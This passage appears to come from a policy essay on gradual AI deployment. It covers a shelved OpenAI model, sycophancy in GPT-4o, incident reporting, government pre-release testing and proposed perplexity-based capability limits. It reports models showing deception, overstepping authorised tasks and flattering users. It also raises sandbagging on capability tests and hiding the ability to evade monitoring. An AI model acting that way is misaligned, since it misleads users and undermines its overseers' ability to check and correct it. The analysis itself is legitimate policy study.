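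OpenAI then went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The reported problems were more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a new model.

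In this case, testing before release was enough to find the fault without exposing anyone outside the company to it. The decision also shows that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a finished model despite competition, but not how often. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and a company loses much less by shelving an upgrade than by shelving its only competitive product.

### Problems that never become cases

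These cases can be described here partly because each problem came to light within days or months. A record that starts in April 2025 cannot yet include a fault that takes five years to recognise. If AI faults surfaced at the pace of serious drug warnings, half of them within seven years and at a steady rate, only about 15 per cent of the faults in a model released that month would be known by now.

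Flattery could itself cause harm slowly. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, and the rollback restored an earlier version of the same model. Users noticed the update easily because the model's behaviour changed abruptly. If the model had become slightly more agreeable with each of ten updates, users might not have spent a weekend complaining or wanted an earlier version back. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Dependence on such advice would build up over months and be hard to distinguish from loneliness or illness that users already had.

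Developers also decide which failures to report and which details to include. Users had complained publicly about the flattering update, and the long-running model had posted its result on a public site, so OpenAI could not have kept either problem entirely to itself. Failures that left no public trace may have been less likely to be reported. OpenAI gave the GPT-4o timeline almost to the hour but omitted the dates of the internal pause. Without those dates, outsiders can't work out D or R for the case OpenAI presents as a success for iterative deployment.

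These cases can therefore establish that fast detection and quick reversal are possible. They can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

### Reporting incidents

A rule requiring developers to report serious incidents would reduce this selection. OpenAI and some of its critics support the idea. When the company published policy proposals in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting were good ideas, though he also pointed to lobbying efforts led by the company's executives.

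Reporting failures would help competitors as much as customers. OpenAI described its long-running model's failures several weeks after it had fixed them and restored access. Another developer testing a similar model in the meantime had to discover the same behaviour for itself. If OpenAI had sent a regulator a confidential notice within days, the regulator could have passed it on and given that developer several weeks' warning.

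Notices about faults tend to reveal progress too. In its July report, OpenAI disclosed both that the model had misbehaved and that it could work alone long enough to settle an open mathematical problem. News of progress may hasten rivals' releases, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race. A reporting rule could limit this effect by requiring developers to report what went wrong and which safeguard failed, but not how capable the model is.

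A legal duty to report incidents would not guarantee complete reporting. Doctors leave most harmful drug reactions unreported, and a company that expects lawsuits has more reason than a doctor to withhold reports. Regulators would probably also need a way to receive reports from employees, customers or the owners of affected systems.

### Government access before release

When a government tests a model before release, the model's first user is not a customer. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. If every developer gave the full 30 days, none would fall behind the others by doing so, which is the main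 advantage over a pause by one company.

Thirty days would have been long enough for testers to notice the flattering update if they had looked for flattery, but it is too short to reveal problems that develop over months of use. A small team of government testers will also miss most rare faults. Asking a developer to add customers one at a time, as the US administration did with GPT-5.6, lengthens T more because it spreads adoption over time.

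The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but governments can also act after a model's release. According to the Lawfare analysis, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic apologised to customers and restored both models on 1 July. Customers who had moved their work to the models had to manage without them for almost three weeks, and the prospect of another withdrawal gives firms a reason to keep an alternative ready.

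### Agreed limits on capability

In September 2026, Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* more bluntly predicted a "reality check" for the company on how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone to get every frontier developer to do it together.

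On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared capability limits that would take the place of a pause and could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind, and said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

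A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Language models read text in small pieces. If p is the probability a model gave to the piece that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, and

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely pieces of text, so lower is better. A week before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and he published the company's own scores as a first step. He admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. It could also hasten releases until a limit is in force.

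Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's scores in return, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, summarises these drawbacks.

Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It misses what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks and receives rewards. Kaplan compared OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal capability score:

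| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit set between the last two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse while keeping the model just as capable, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so. If a limit restricts only the first stage, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

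He would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This deals with the first objection and partly with the third. Gaming is harder to rule out. A developer can also make a finished model do worse on a capability test, and a model that can evade monitoring may be able to hide that ability. Neither proposal names an outside body to run the measurements.

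Both measure models, so they would slow developers but not adoption. A limit helps gradual deployment if it holds developers at one level for at least as long as people need to find and fix that level's problems. Under the OpenAI proposal, a developer may move on once it has evidence of safeguards, which could happen before slower problems have appeared. A minimum period of use at each level would tie the limit directly to D + R.

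How a limit is lifted also affects the gap between the first and last users. If each developer must demonstrate its own safeguards, developers will probably pass the threshold at different times, and customers of the later ones can learn from the experience of earlier customers. If the limit is lifted for the whole industry when it reaches a shared milestone, several companies may have finished models waiting and release them in the same week.
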